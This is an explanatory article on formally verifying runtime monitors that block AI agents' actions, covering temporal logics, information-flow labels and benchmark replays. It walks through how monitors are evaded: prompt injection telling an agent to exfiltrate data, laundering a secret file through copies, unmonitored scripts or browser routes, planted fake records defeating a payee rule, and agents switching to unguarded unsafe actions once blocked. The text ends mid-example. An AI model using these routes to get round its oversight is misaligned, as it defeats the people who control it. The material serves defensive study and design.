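# Formal verification of runtime monitors for AI agents: matching executable checks to a formal specification

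## What runtime monitors, formal specifications and soundness proofs are

A runtime monitor is a program that observes an AI agent's actions as they happen and reports or blocks those that break a rule. An agent here is a language model together with the software that lets it act. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) describes a loop in which the model proposes an action, the software executes it by calling a tool and returns the result to the model, and the process repeats until the task ends. A monitor that can block actions sits between the proposal and the execution. Formally verifying such a monitor means proving, in a form that a machine can check, that it enforces its rule whatever the agent tries to do.

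Researchers prove properties of the monitor because it is conventional software, and often small, whereas nobody can prove much about the language model. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) treats the model as an opaque component whose internal reasoning cannot be verified, but whose observable behaviour a monitor can still hold to a rule. The proof in *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) also treats the model as opaque, representing it as a procedure with no body that may return any action of the permitted type. The result therefore holds for every model, regardless of its training or any manipulation by an attacker.

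An event is the record of one action in the form the monitor receives, such as read(file) or send(host). A trace is the sequence of events in one run of the agent. A specification is a rule stated in a language with an exact mathematical meaning, so every trace either satisfies it or does not. A policy is the set of rules a particular monitor must enforce.

### Reference monitors and runtime verification

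The idea is much older than language models. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) advised the United States Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer when any of them might be malicious. Its central proposal was a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson required the mechanism that does the checking to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

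Anderson then compared GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, with these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system mostly ran with that check suspended, even when working on a user's behalf, so the check did not always apply. The system also failed the third requirement, which makes a formal proof conceivable, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to analyze completely.

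Runtime verification has a different origin and takes its name from a 2001 workshop on problems at the border of formal verification and testing. At NASA's Ames Research Center, Klaus Havelund and Grigore Rosu proposed a tool that checked single runs of Java programs against rules in temporal logic, a notation for stating the order of events. To prove that a program obeys a rule in all its possible runs, someone must first describe the whole program mathematically, which is slow and easy to get wrong. A monitor works on the real program instead. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which applies the idea to limits on what agents spend, cites a 2009 survey by Leucker and Schallhart for the method's limitation, which is that a monitor decides only about the run it observes. This limitation is modest for an agent, provided that the monitor is present in every run and can block actions. Verifying the monitor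 then establishes a claim about all runs of the monitor, which is a far smaller program than the agent.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on formally verifying agents' plans, rates runtime monitoring as the most mature part of the field and the only one with demonstrated use in production. According to the survey, the guarantees from monitoring extend only one step or a short way ahead.

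### A rule and its one-bit monitor

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000), which gave monitors of this kind their mathematical theory, illustrates it with a rule that forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. A monitor can enforce this rule with a single two-valued variable. The rule is too restrictive for an agent, since most useful tasks involve reading some file and then sending something. A more usable version forbids an agent that has read a file labelled secret from sending anything to a host that isn't on an approved list.

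Let Secret be the set of labelled files and Approved the set of hosts on the list. A trace e₁, e₂, …, eₙ satisfies the specification when the following holds for every pair of positions i < j:

if eᵢ = read(f) with f ∈ Secret, and eⱼ = send(h), then h ∈ Approved.

The monitor for this specification stores one bit, b, which starts at 0, and treats each event as follows.

- On read(f), it allows the event, and if f ∈ Secret it sets b to 1.
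- On send(h), it allows the event if b = 0 or h ∈ Approved, and otherwise blocks it.
- On any other event, it allows the event and leaves b alone.

Nothing resets b to 0 during a run, because anything the language model has read may appear in what it writes later. Suppose payroll.csv is secret, notes.txt is not, and example.com is the only approved host. Two short traces follow.

| Trace | Event | b before | Verdict | b after |
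|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | read(notes.txt) | 0 | allow | 0 |
| First | send(paste.net) | 0 | allow | 0 |
| First | read(payroll.csv) | 0 | allow | 1 |
| First | send(example.com) | 1 | allow | 1 |
| Second | read(payroll.csv) | 0 | allow | 1 |
| Second | read(notes.txt) | 1 | allow | 1 |
| Second | send(paste.net) | 1 | block | 1 |

The monitor allows every action in the first trace. In the second, it blocks a request to the same host that it allowed in the first. A filter that judged each request in isolation could not do this. The rule depends only on the order of events, so the monitor blocks the request without checking its content, even if the agent wanted to send only its harmless notes. People who adopt the rule accept that it will block some innocent messages.

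Schneider's monitors end the whole run at the first violation, whereas the one described here drops the offending event and lets the agent continue. In either case, a monitor that can only allow or refuse actions can enforce only rules whose violations are visible in the trace so far. *Kairos* (2026) notes this limit and presents a design that can also hold an action and release it later.

### Soundness and transparency

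The three clauses above, stated precisely, form a formal model, which is a mathematical description of the monitor that people prove theorems about. (This "model" is unrelated to the language model.) The theorem they most want to prove is soundness, which means that every trace the monitor allows satisfies the specification. For the one-bit monitor, the key step in the proof is to show that b equals 1 whenever the agent has already read a secret file.

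Soundness covers every trace, including those an attacker has arranged. David and colleagues describe an agent that tests a client's website for weaknesses and finds a page with hidden instructions to send its findings to evil.com. If the agent obeys, the attempt produces an event whose target is outside the permitted scope, and the monitor denies it. Neither the verdict nor the proof depends on why the agent made the attempt.

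Soundness is easy to achieve on its own, because a monitor that blocks everything is sound: the empty trace breaks no rule. Schneider makes the same point about policies. Enforcing a stricter policy also enforces any laxer one, and the strictest policy permits no execution. Monitors therefore need a second property, transparency, which means that they leave unchanged every trace that already satisfies the specification. *More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) describes monitors as machines that read a program's sequence of actions and transform it when it deviates from the policy. Transparency requires that they transform it only then. The one-bit monitor has both properties. It blocks a send only when b is 1 and the host is not on the list, and letting that send through would break the specification.

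### Language models as judges

Many deployed agents use a different kind of check, in which a second language model reads the proposed action and decides whether to allow it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this kind of check for the company's coding agent. Fixed rules first allow actions with little potential for harm, such as reading files or editing them inside the project. Everything else goes to a language model classifier, which sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision.

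The full pipeline wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but then wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as consent.

These figures fall short of an ideal reviewer's, but the judge, a classifier, did much better than human reviewers in one experiment. Anthropic made it the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published at the time, reported an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom met one clearly dangerous command among the requests for approval. The testers refused it in 13.6% of cases, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The numbers come from the vendor, and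 the testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own code, but the gap is very wide. Anthropic adds that the classifier "does not eliminate risk" and advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Unlike the one-bit monitor, a judge of this kind can consider what the user wanted. For example, a list of hosts cannot settle whether "clean up old branches" authorises deleting branches on a shared server, because that depends on what the request means. But a judge's miss rate on past actions guarantees nothing about the next one, especially when an attacker has written text to mislead the judge. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) object to judges because they are probabilistic and open to prompt injection, the planting of instructions in material that a language model reads. A rule-based monitor always gives the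 same verdict on the same trace, and people can prove theorems about its behaviour on all traces. However, it can enforce only what someone has expressed in terms of events. The two can work together, and in Anthropic's product most of the user's fixed permission rules still apply before the classifier runs.

### From what people meant to what the agent does

A soundness theorem is a mathematical statement. It applies to the payroll data that an agent's deployer cares about only if each item in this list matches the next: what people meant, the specification, the formal model, the production code (the monitor program that runs in deployment), the events, and the real effects of the agent's actions. In the example, each of these matches can fail separately.

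The specification may not express what people meant, because it mentions only files that carry the label. Suppose the agent copies payroll.csv to draft.txt, which the monitor receives as a copy event and ignores, then reads draft.txt and sends its contents to paste.net. No event in this trace reads a labelled file, so the trace satisfies the specification and the monitor correctly allows it, even though the payroll data has left the company. Sistla and colleagues designed Tether, a monitor for agents that run shell commands, around a case like this. In their example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a sensitive inventory over it, and issues the same upload command again. The monitor has to allow the first upload and deny the second, which it can do because each copy passes the source's label to the destination.

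The formal model may fail to satisfy the specification. For example, it might update the bit b one event late, so that b is still 0 after the agent reads payroll.csv and becomes 1 only after the next event. The model would then allow the trace read(payroll.csv), send(paste.net), which the specification forbids. Requiring a soundness proof catches this mistake, because any attempt to prove this model sound will fail on that trace.

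Production code can differ from its model even when the model is correct. Suppose the model approves a host only if its name equals a name on the approved list. A programmer who wants subdomains to work might instead check whether the host's name ends with an approved name. If example.com is on the list, that check also accepts badexample.com. The theorem still holds for the model, but the deployed monitor would let the agent send the payroll to badexample.com.

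The event mapping, the software that turns real actions into the monitor's events, may work from the text of the agent's commands. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the command text shows only that a program started, so the monitor receives no send event even though the script opens a connection to paste.net. Sistla and colleagues name network calls inside a Python script as a typical side effect that existing policy layers miss. Schneider had already warned that the two-valued variable enforces the intended rule only if the definition of Send includes every way of sending a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target".

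Finally, the agent may have a second route to the network. Suppose an operator adds a browser tool that connects directly, while the monitor guards only the command line. Every event the monitor receives is accurate, but it receives no events for what the agent sends through the browser. Complete mediation rules this out by requiring every action with an outside effect to pass through the monitor. This is Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the check, and *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) concludes that mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act. Whether that is true depends on how the machine is configured. The theorem in *Stop Means Stop* (2026), which concerns controls in frameworks for building agents, assumes that every action with side effects waits for the monitor's release. The paper states that it meets this assumption by operational means and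 does not prove it.

A machine-checked proof normally covers only the step from the specification to the formal model. Anderson had already asked for a proof that the modelled system is secure and a separate demonstration that the implementation corresponds to the model. David and colleagues use Lean, a proof assistant (a program for writing proofs and checking them mechanically), to confirm that their theorems follow from the definitions. They list the further assumptions needed to carry the result over to a deployed system. The machine check in *PerMIT* (2026), a system that protects agents' stored memory, likewise certifies the statements as formalised but does not establish whether the model matches the deployed software.

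Some projects apply their proofs more directly to the code that runs. In Tether, the monitor that runs is the same Lean definition that the proofs are about, which leaves much less room for a fault like the one with host names. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorising what agents do, some proofs are about the checking functions that run and others are about companion models.

A proof's trusted base is everything the proof leaves out but that must work correctly for the result to hold of the deployed system. For Tether, Sistla and colleagues list the kernel of the host operating system, the layer that traces system calls (a program's requests to that kernel), the temporary file system in which commands first run, the network proxy, the code that infers actions from system calls, and Lean's own proof checker, compiler and runtime. Moon and Varshney list the policy itself, the verifier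 and compiler of Dafny (the programming language in which they wrote their proof), and the assumption that every real effect passes through the interface they modelled. Neither list includes the language model. The benefit of these proofs is that people rely on components they can at least inspect instead of one that nobody can verify.

Inspection also has limits, and an operating-system kernel does not easily meet Anderson's requirement of smallness. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a recently disclosed flaw that had been in the Linux kernel for nearly a decade and could let a program gain privileges it should not have.

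## Choosing an enforceable rule and writing it as a specification

People want agents to follow some rules that no monitor can enforce, even if it is proven correct. Whoever writes a specification must therefore first check whether a monitor could detect a violation in time to prevent it. If it could, the writer must then find a language that can express the rule and that the people responsible for the rule can read.

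### Rules that a monitor can enforce by stopping the run

Schneider worked out the limits of monitors that follow a program's steps and end the run when the next step would break the policy. Such a monitor can use only the events so far in the current run, not future events or other runs that might have happened. Any rule it enforces must therefore meet three conditions.

- The rule judges each trace by itself, without reference to other traces.
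- If a finite trace breaks the rule, every continuation of that trace breaks it too.
- Every trace that breaks the rule, however long, already does so after finitely many events.

Rules that meet all three are safety properties, which informally require that some bad thing never happens. Write P(σ) for "the trace σ satisfies the rule", and call a finite beginning of a trace a prefix. Then P is a safety property when the following holds for every σ:

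if P(σ) is false, then σ has a finite prefix σ′ such that P(τ) is false for every trace τ that begins with σ′.

The payroll rule qualifies. After read(payroll.csv), send(paste.net), nothing the agent does later can make the trace acceptable.

The second condition excludes some rules that look just as ordinary. Suppose an agent must log every branch it deletes. The trace violates this rule between the deletion and the log entry, and the run could end there if the agent crashes or exhausts its budget. A monitor that can only stop runs would therefore have to block the deletion, which would also prevent the valid run in which the log entry follows. If the rule instead requires the agent to log each deletion before making it, the rule becomes a safety property and serves much the same purpose.

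The converse of Schneider's result does not hold, because some safety properties are unenforceable. His example is a limit, in seconds, on how long a user may wait for a resource. A violation shows in a finite prefix, but a monitor cannot prevent it by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. A rule that an agent must acknowledge every security alert within ten minutes is unenforceable for the same reason. Basin et al. (2012) refined the theory by separating the events a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. If the alert rule counts the agent's actions instead of minutes, a monitor can enforce it by ending the run, although the alert then stays unacknowledged.

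Schneider also showed that several monitors of this kind running together enforce exactly the conjunction of their rules, so an author can write a policy as a collection of small rules, each with its own monitor.

### Holding actions back and inserting new ones

The one-bit monitor for the payroll rule refuses a message and lets the agent continue. According to Schneider, a monitor that can either refuse a step or end the run can enforce no more rules than one that can only end the run. A monitor that can delay actions can enforce more. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses edit automata, which are state machines that can suppress an action the program attempts or insert one it did not attempt. Such a monitor can delay an action by suppressing it and inserting it later. In the branch example, it would tell the agent that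 the deletion had succeeded, wait for the log entry, and only then carry out both. If the run ended before the log entry, the branch would still exist.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that monitors of this kind can enforce what they call infinite renewal properties, provided that the empty trace complies and an algorithm can decide whether any finite trace does. A rule is an infinite renewal property when an infinite trace satisfies it if and only if infinitely many of the trace's prefixes do. The monitor releases all the actions it is holding each time the trace reaches a compliant prefix, so it eventually releases every action in a valid run.

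This class includes every safety property and some liveness properties. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens; formally, every finite trace has a continuation that satisfies it. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a rule that any run containing at least one action must eventually include an audit. But a rule that the agent must eventually close every connection it opens falls outside the class. An agent could always open its next connection before closing the last one: open 1, open 2, close 1, open 3, close 2, and so on forever. The infinite run complies because every connection is eventually closed, but at least one connection is always open after the first event, so the monitor could never release the actions it holds.

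Monitors can enforce fewer rules in practice than in theory. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot simulate sending an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send the email. This matters for agents because a language model usually chooses its next action from the result of the last one. If the monitor holds back a search, the model has no result to use. Holding back works best for actions whose result is easy to predict, such as a deletion that returns only a success message.

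### Three verdicts on an unfinished run

Many specifications are written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes the order of events with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Its formulas describe infinite traces, but a monitor has only the beginning of one. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* therefore uses three verdicts: true if every continuation of the trace so far satisfies the formula, false if none does, and inconclusive otherwise.

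*Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) illustrates the inconclusive case with the formula "p until q". For an agent, p could be "the action only reads" and q "the user approves the plan". After ten reads without an approval, the verdict is still inconclusive. It becomes true if the user approves the plan and false if the agent writes before then. A monitor can compute such verdicts by formula progression, rewriting the formula after each event into whatever the rest of the trace must satisfy. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) proves this technique sound, and complete up to finite traces, for three-valued LTL.

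A monitor can never reach a verdict on some formulas, such as the rule that whenever an agent downloads customer data, it later deletes them. No finite trace refutes this rule, because the deletion may still come, and none confirms it, because the agent may download more. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, calls a prefix "ugly" if no continuation can produce a definite verdict, and every prefix is ugly for this rule. Delaying the download until the deletion arrives would be useless, since the agent needs the data in between. Adding a deadline, such as fifty actions, turns the rule into a safety property. A monitor that stops the run at the deadline still leaves the data undeleted, but an edit automaton could insert the deletion itself.

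The payroll rule has a milder version of this problem. Its verdict can never be "true", because the agent could always go on to read a secret file and send something to paste.net. A monitor for such a rule has to treat "inconclusive" as permission, so its approval of an action shows only that the trace has not violated the rule yet.

The lecture notes also prove that a definite verdict is permanent, which causes problems once a monitor can block actions. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, considers a rule that an agent never makes an unapproved request. If the monitor's trace includes attempts, the first blocked attempt violates the rule permanently, and a monitor that blocks on every violation will then refuse all later requests, including approved ones. Ferrando instead applies the rule to completed effects. If u is the sequence of actions carried out so far and x is the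 action now requested, the monitor allows x exactly when u followed by x satisfies the rule. A blocked attempt goes into the audit log but leaves u unchanged.

Ferrando proves by induction that the completed effects always satisfy a safety rule under this scheme. The empty sequence satisfies the rule, and each released action keeps the sequence compliant. The proof assumes that every effect passes through the monitor, that checks and effects happen one at a time, and that a refusal stops the action.

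### Rules about other runs and rules about meaning

The strongest form of confidentiality for the payroll file would be non-interference, which means that nothing the agent sends to outsiders depends on the file's contents. Non-interference is a property of sets of traces. Suppose the agent reads the file and then writes to a supplier, "we can order now" if the wage bill is low and "we will order next quarter" if it is high. Either message looks harmless on its own. Detecting the leak requires comparing the two runs, and a monitor observes only one. Schneider therefore excludes information flow from his class.

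Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter rule, which guarantees that no such flow occurs. The payroll rule is an attempt at such a rule, and it blocks some harmless messages as a result.

Rules about meaning fail for another reason. "The agent must not promise a customer a refund" could be a safety property, because one email can break it and no later email can undo the violation. But Ligatti and colleagues' theorems require an algorithm that decides whether a finite trace complies, and nobody can write one that identifies promises exactly. A specification can forbid the word "refund", but this catches some harmless emails and misses "we'll send your money back". Alternatively, a language model can classify the text and send the monitor an event `promisesRefund(email)`. A proof about the monitor then takes the classifier's output as given,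 so it does not cover the classifier's errors.

### Permit and forbid rules

The choice of language is easiest to judge on one rule, so take again the rule that forbids an agent that has read a secret file from sending anything to an unapproved host. The simplest languages decide each request separately, from the action and its arguments. Cedar, Amazon's authorisation language, is of this type. A first attempt might be:

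forbid send(h) when h ∉ Approved

Read aloud, this is "refuse any message to a host that is not on the list". It is too strict, because it also stops an agent that has read only notes.txt. Leaving the rule out is too lax, and no condition on h alone will do, because the verdict depends on what the agent has read. The usual way round this is to bring in state from outside:

forbid send(h) when h ∉ Approved and session.readSecret

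This rule relies on other code to set the flag session.readSecret after a secret read. It needs only one flag of memory, and an auditor with no training in logic can follow it. However, the rule's meaning depends partly on the code that sets the flag, and a proof about the rule language does not cover that code.

Two languages designed for agents are near this end of the range. AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, combines triggers, predicates and enforcement actions. For the payroll rule, the trigger would be sending, the predicate would test the host and the flag, and the action would be a refusal. Progent, by Shi and colleagues, controls which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes both as rule languages over the current call, with partial or hand-coded access to history.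 It credits AgentSpec, but not Progent, with a formal semantics. The comparison covers each system only as evaluated in its own paper, and it notes that a determined rule writer could express more in AgentSpec.

### Past-time temporal logic

Past-time temporal logic brings the history into the rule itself. Let readSecret stand for reading any labelled file and sendOut for sending to any host that is not on the list. The rule becomes:

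□ (sendOut → ¬ ⧫ readSecret)

The box means "at every moment" and the diamond means "at some moment up to now". The formula therefore means that at every moment, if the agent is sending to an unapproved host, it has not read a secret file up to that moment.

The monitor can check this with a single bit instead of storing the history, because ⧫ readSecret is true now exactly if readSecret is true now or ⧫ readSecret was true one event ago. This is the bit b of the one-bit monitor, which an author can derive from the formula instead of inventing it. Each further past-time operator adds one bit, regardless of how long the run is.

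The form of the formula also prevents an author from writing a liveness rule by accident. Any rule of the form "at every moment, some statement about the past holds" is a safety property, because the events so far determine whether the statement is true and later events cannot undo a violation.

Legibility suffers once rules have exceptions. Suppose a user may clear the agent to send again after a secret read. The logic has an operator S, "since", where φ S ψ means that ψ held at some point and φ has held at every point after it. The rule is then:

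□ (sendOut → ¬ (¬cleared S readSecret))

The agent must not send to an unapproved host if it has read a secret file and nobody has cleared it since. The monitor still needs only one bit of memory, but the two negations make the rule harder to read, and a misplaced bracket in the formula would change its meaning.

### Metric first-order temporal logic

The formula with "since" has a gap. If the agent has read both payroll.csv and plans.doc, a clearance that the user meant for plans.doc also covers the payroll. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds variables, which can tie a clearance to a particular file, and time limits. With released(f) for the user's consent to release the file f, and times in hours:

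□ ∀h ∀f (sendOut(h) ∧ ⧫ readSecret(f) → ⧫[0,24] released(f))

In words, the formula requires that at every moment, for every host h and file f, if the agent is sending to the unapproved host h and has ever read the secret file f, then the user has released f within the last 24 hours. An agent that has read both files now needs a release for each. If a release is missing, the monitor can report which file lacks one.

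The time limit should apply to the user's consent. If it applied to readSecret instead, the agent could read the payroll, wait a day and then send it. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that limits consent this way with MonPoly, an established MFOTL monitor. MonPoly accepted a data export 12 hours after the user's consent and flagged the same export at 48 hours.

For this formula, the monitor now has to keep tables in memory listing every secret file the agent has read and every release from the last 24 hours. The tables grow with the number of files, so no fixed amount of memory is enough for all runs. Schneider anticipated such rules but expected real security policies to need only modest storage. Measurements by Kekatos and colleagues support that expectation so far. MonPoly used 8 to 14 megabytes on their logs and processed at least 52,000 events a second, far more than any agent produces.

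The larger drawback of a formula is that some people who need to understand it may not be able to read it. Kekatos and colleagues argue that a declarative formula is easier to audit and reuse than code written for one application. That is probably right for an auditor who reads logic, but the manager who owns the payroll data most likely does not, and will depend on someone else's reading of the formula.

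### Information-flow labels

None of these formulas catches an agent that copies payroll.csv to draft.txt and reads the copy. An author could add a clause for copies of a secret file, then another for copies of copies, but an agent can always make the chain one step longer. Information-flow labels handle chains of any length because the monitor updates the labels at each step. Let L(f) be the set of labels on a file f and L(agent) the set on the agent. The specification has a clause for each kind of event.

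- After copy(f, g), L(g) becomes L(f).
- After read(f), L(agent) becomes L(agent) ∪ L(f).
- After write(g), L(g) becomes L(g) ∪ L(agent).
- The monitor allows send(h) exactly when secret ∉ L(agent) or h ∈ Approved.

The last clause allows the message if nothing secret has reached the agent or if the host is on the list. In the copying trace, draft.txt gets the label "secret" from payroll.csv, the agent gets it from draft.txt, and the monitor blocks the message to paste.net. Tether, the monitor for shell commands, carries labels through copies this way.

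The monitor has to store a set of labels for every file for as long as the file exists, which may be longer than one run. The clause about sending is easy to read, but the other clauses are also part of the specification, and if its author forgets a kind of event, such as compressing a file into an archive, data can lose its label. Everything the agent writes after reading the payroll is labelled secret, even a shopping list, and so is whatever another agent writes after reading that list. Unless people remove labels by hand, the monitor will block more and more harmless work.

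### Replaying recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested how much the more expressive rules help, using agent runs that the makers of security benchmarks had already published. They turned the tool calls in these runs into events and checked the events against MFOTL rules. Most of the runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. They also used STAC, a set of 483 chains of tool calls in which each call looks harmless but the whole chain does damage.

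Five general rules each required an earlier approval for one class of risky action: destroying data, switching off protections, making payments, sending data out, and changing devices or settings. For destructive actions the formula was:

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ⧫ approved(a))

A script classified tools by searching their names for words such as "delete" or "transfer". In AgentDojo's runs of the language model GPT-4o, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). They flagged the final step of 347 STAC chains (71.8%), but only 23.6% of the unsafe records in R-Judge, a benchmark where most of the harm lies in what a text means. Three other monitors agreed with MonPoly on the same 347 chains. One of them was VeriMon, whose algorithm has a machine-checked proof.

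That agreement is good evidence that the monitors work, but the detection rates do little to show that temporal logic helps. No AgentDojo run contains an approval, so the condition in each rule always fails and the rule flags every action of its class. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have reached the same verdicts. The problem is worst in the banking tasks, where the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because banking agents routinely make payments. The researchers consider the general rules suitable for selecting runs for human review but too imprecise for blocking.

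Rules with variables did better. In place of an approval, one rule required that the agent had already come across the payee in the account's records:

□ ∀p (transfer(p) → ⧫ knownPayee(p))

A similar rule for office tasks required that an email's recipient had already appeared in a directory or calendar entry.

| Tasks | What the rule flags | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
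| Banking | Any payment | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| Banking | Payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
| Office | Any message or export | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
| Office | Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

The new rules flag only five fewer harmless runs in banking and two fewer in office work, so Kekatos and colleagues pooled harmless runs from all the language models in AgentDojo's records. In this larger set, the new rules removed 75 false alarms in 700 banking runs and 37 in 1,376 office runs. The researchers report very small p-values for these reductions. But the new rules flag only a subset of what the old ones flag, so they could hardly have raised more false alarms. The better evidence is that false alarms fell proportionally much more than detections did, at least in banking.

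The payee rule was also easy to defeat. The script counted a payee as known if an account number had appeared in text formatted like a bank record, and an attacker can write such text. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line of this kind, the monitor stopped flagging 94% of the banking attacks it had caught, and the equivalent line for email recipients worked on 99%. They then changed the script to count a payee as known only if it came from the answer to a lookup that the agent itself had made. None of the planted lines worked against this version, and the figures in the table did not change. An attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup could still get through. The two definitions give identical results until someone attacks them, so an author could not have chosen between them by testing on ordinary runs.

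Time limits remain untested on recorded attacks because none of the three benchmarks records when events happened. MonPoly's verdicts on consent after 12 and 48 hours came from logs that the researchers wrote themselves, so they show that the language can express such a rule but not how often it would help. AgentDojo runs also contain no approvals, because the user sends only one message, at the start, and never has a chance to approve anything. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks with about seven user messages per run, 52.5% of runs contain explicit permission before the agent changes anything, but τ-bench has no attacks. Kekatos and colleagues propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for each event, including the time, an identifier for any approval, and the source of the data. They add that the approval field will stay empty unless the user gets a turn in which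 to approve.

A replay also cannot show what an agent does after a monitor blocks it, which could matter a lot. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites an experiment on τ-bench in which the safeguards stopped 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, however, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely, because they switched to unsafe actions that the safeguards did not stop. The survey cautions that this evidence comes from a single study.

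### Several languages for one agent

Each language suits some rules and not others, so Ferrando argues against picking just one. His system, AgenticRV, passes events from an agent to several monitors, each with its own language and its own selection of the data. The system translates their verdicts into a common set (permit, reject, inconclusive or error) and combines them under a policy, such as blocking the action if any monitor rejects it.

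He tested the idea on an agent that responds to computer incidents. A temporal monitor allowed a repair only if the agent had obtained approval within the last six steps and made a backup within the last three. It also refused reports that carried a "secret" flag. The second monitor, a short program, checked each report's destination and searched its text for a particular secret string. Across seven scripted scenarios, the agent made 34 requests, six of them unsafe. All six went through with no monitor, two with either monitor alone, and none with both. Neither monitor blocked a safe request.

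Ferrando wrote the scenarios so that each monitor would miss something, and no language model chose the actions. The results therefore show that the parts work together, but not how often real agents would need both sets of checks or whether a single language would fail. Both sets could probably be written in MFOTL, given an event that reports whether the text contains the string. The reason to use several languages is practical. The text check takes a few lines of ordinary code, the ordering rule takes one line of logic, and each would be clumsier in the other's notation. Running several monitors adds little delay. The first added about 0.3 milliseconds to a tool call and eight together added about 0.9, although these were dummy monitors that answered immediately.

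Deciding what each monitor receives is harder. Ferrando's exact condition is that the rule must give the same answer on any two traces that are identical after filtering. He violated this condition in a second experiment, where the agent needed approval for the particular incident it was reporting on. When he removed the incident's identifier from the events, the monitor accepted an approval for one incident as permission to report on another. Filtering can also alter a rule about order. The six-step limit on approvals counts only the events that reach the monitor, so filtering out routine diagnostic events to save time makes an old approval appear more recent, and the monitor will allow repairs that the same formula used to block.

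## Checking that the specification says what was meant

A soundness proof shows only that a monitor enforces its specification, which may itself be wrong. If a typing mistake leaves the payroll rule forbidding nothing, a monitor that allows everything is sound, and a proof assistant will accept the proof. Such a proof can do more harm than no proof, because people may stop looking for mistakes once they hear that the monitor is verified. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes the same danger for plans, where a checker using the wrong formula may find no violation in an unsafe plan.

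No proof can fully establish that a specification says what was meant, because one side of the comparison is what a person had in mind. But several checks catch common mistakes, and most of them take little effort.

### Translating rules from ordinary language

People usually state a rule in ordinary language, which a language model can then translate into a formula. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, these translations are often well formed but wrong in meaning. Leading models write grammatical LTL formulas more than 90% of the time. The survey's figures for correct meaning come from a different task, planning, where only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations were right.

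The lower figure comes from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for translation into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems. A PDDL problem file lists the objects in a small world, their starting state and a goal, and a program called a planner then searches for steps that reach the goal. Of the files that GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% were grammatical and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. A planner could therefore have produced a valid plan for the wrong problem in about seven cases out of ten.

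Earlier evaluations had checked only whether a planner could solve the generated problem. Zuo and colleagues instead compared each file with a correct reference. They turned both files into graphs that link objects to facts, filled in goal facts that a file may leave implicit, and tested whether the graphs matched. They proved that the test accepts a file exactly when it describes an equivalent problem, but they made it efficient for only three kinds of planning problem. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) still checked meaning for only those three, and evaluated files from three others, including logistics, by their structure. A company writing new rules for its agents does not even have a correct reference to compare them with.

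The percentages are of little use for estimating how often a current model would get the payroll rule wrong. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and was given no worked examples, and many of the problems contain dozens of facts, any one of which can make the whole file wrong if mistranslated. The survey attributes the 34.2% to the best model trained for the task, and it gives the evidence for seven of its nine main claims the lowest certainty rating. Current models can probably still produce translations that parse and run but differ in meaning from the original.

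Some translation tools prompt the user to clarify an ambiguous requirement, and others split a long requirement into simpler parts. Both methods reduce errors, according to the survey, but none of the studies it covers had an error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks.

### Vacuous, tautological and weak rules

The payroll rule in past-time temporal logic was:

□ (sendOut → ¬ ⧫ readSecret)

The specification forbids the agent from sending data to an unapproved host at any time after it reads a secret file. Small changes can make the specification incorrect in three ways.

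A vacuous rule holds only because the situation it describes never arises. Suppose the formula is right and readSecret stands for reading a file with the label "secret", but the company's labelling software writes "confidential". No event counts as readSecret, so the agent can read the payroll and send it anywhere without breaking the rule. Studying the formula won't reveal the mistake, because the mistake is in the labels. The rule's author can find it by replaying recorded runs and counting how often each event in the rule occurs. If the count for readSecret is zero in runs where the agent read the payroll, something is wrong.

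A tautological rule is true of every trace, whatever the agent does. Leaving out one pair of brackets is enough:

□ sendOut → ¬ ⧫ readSecret

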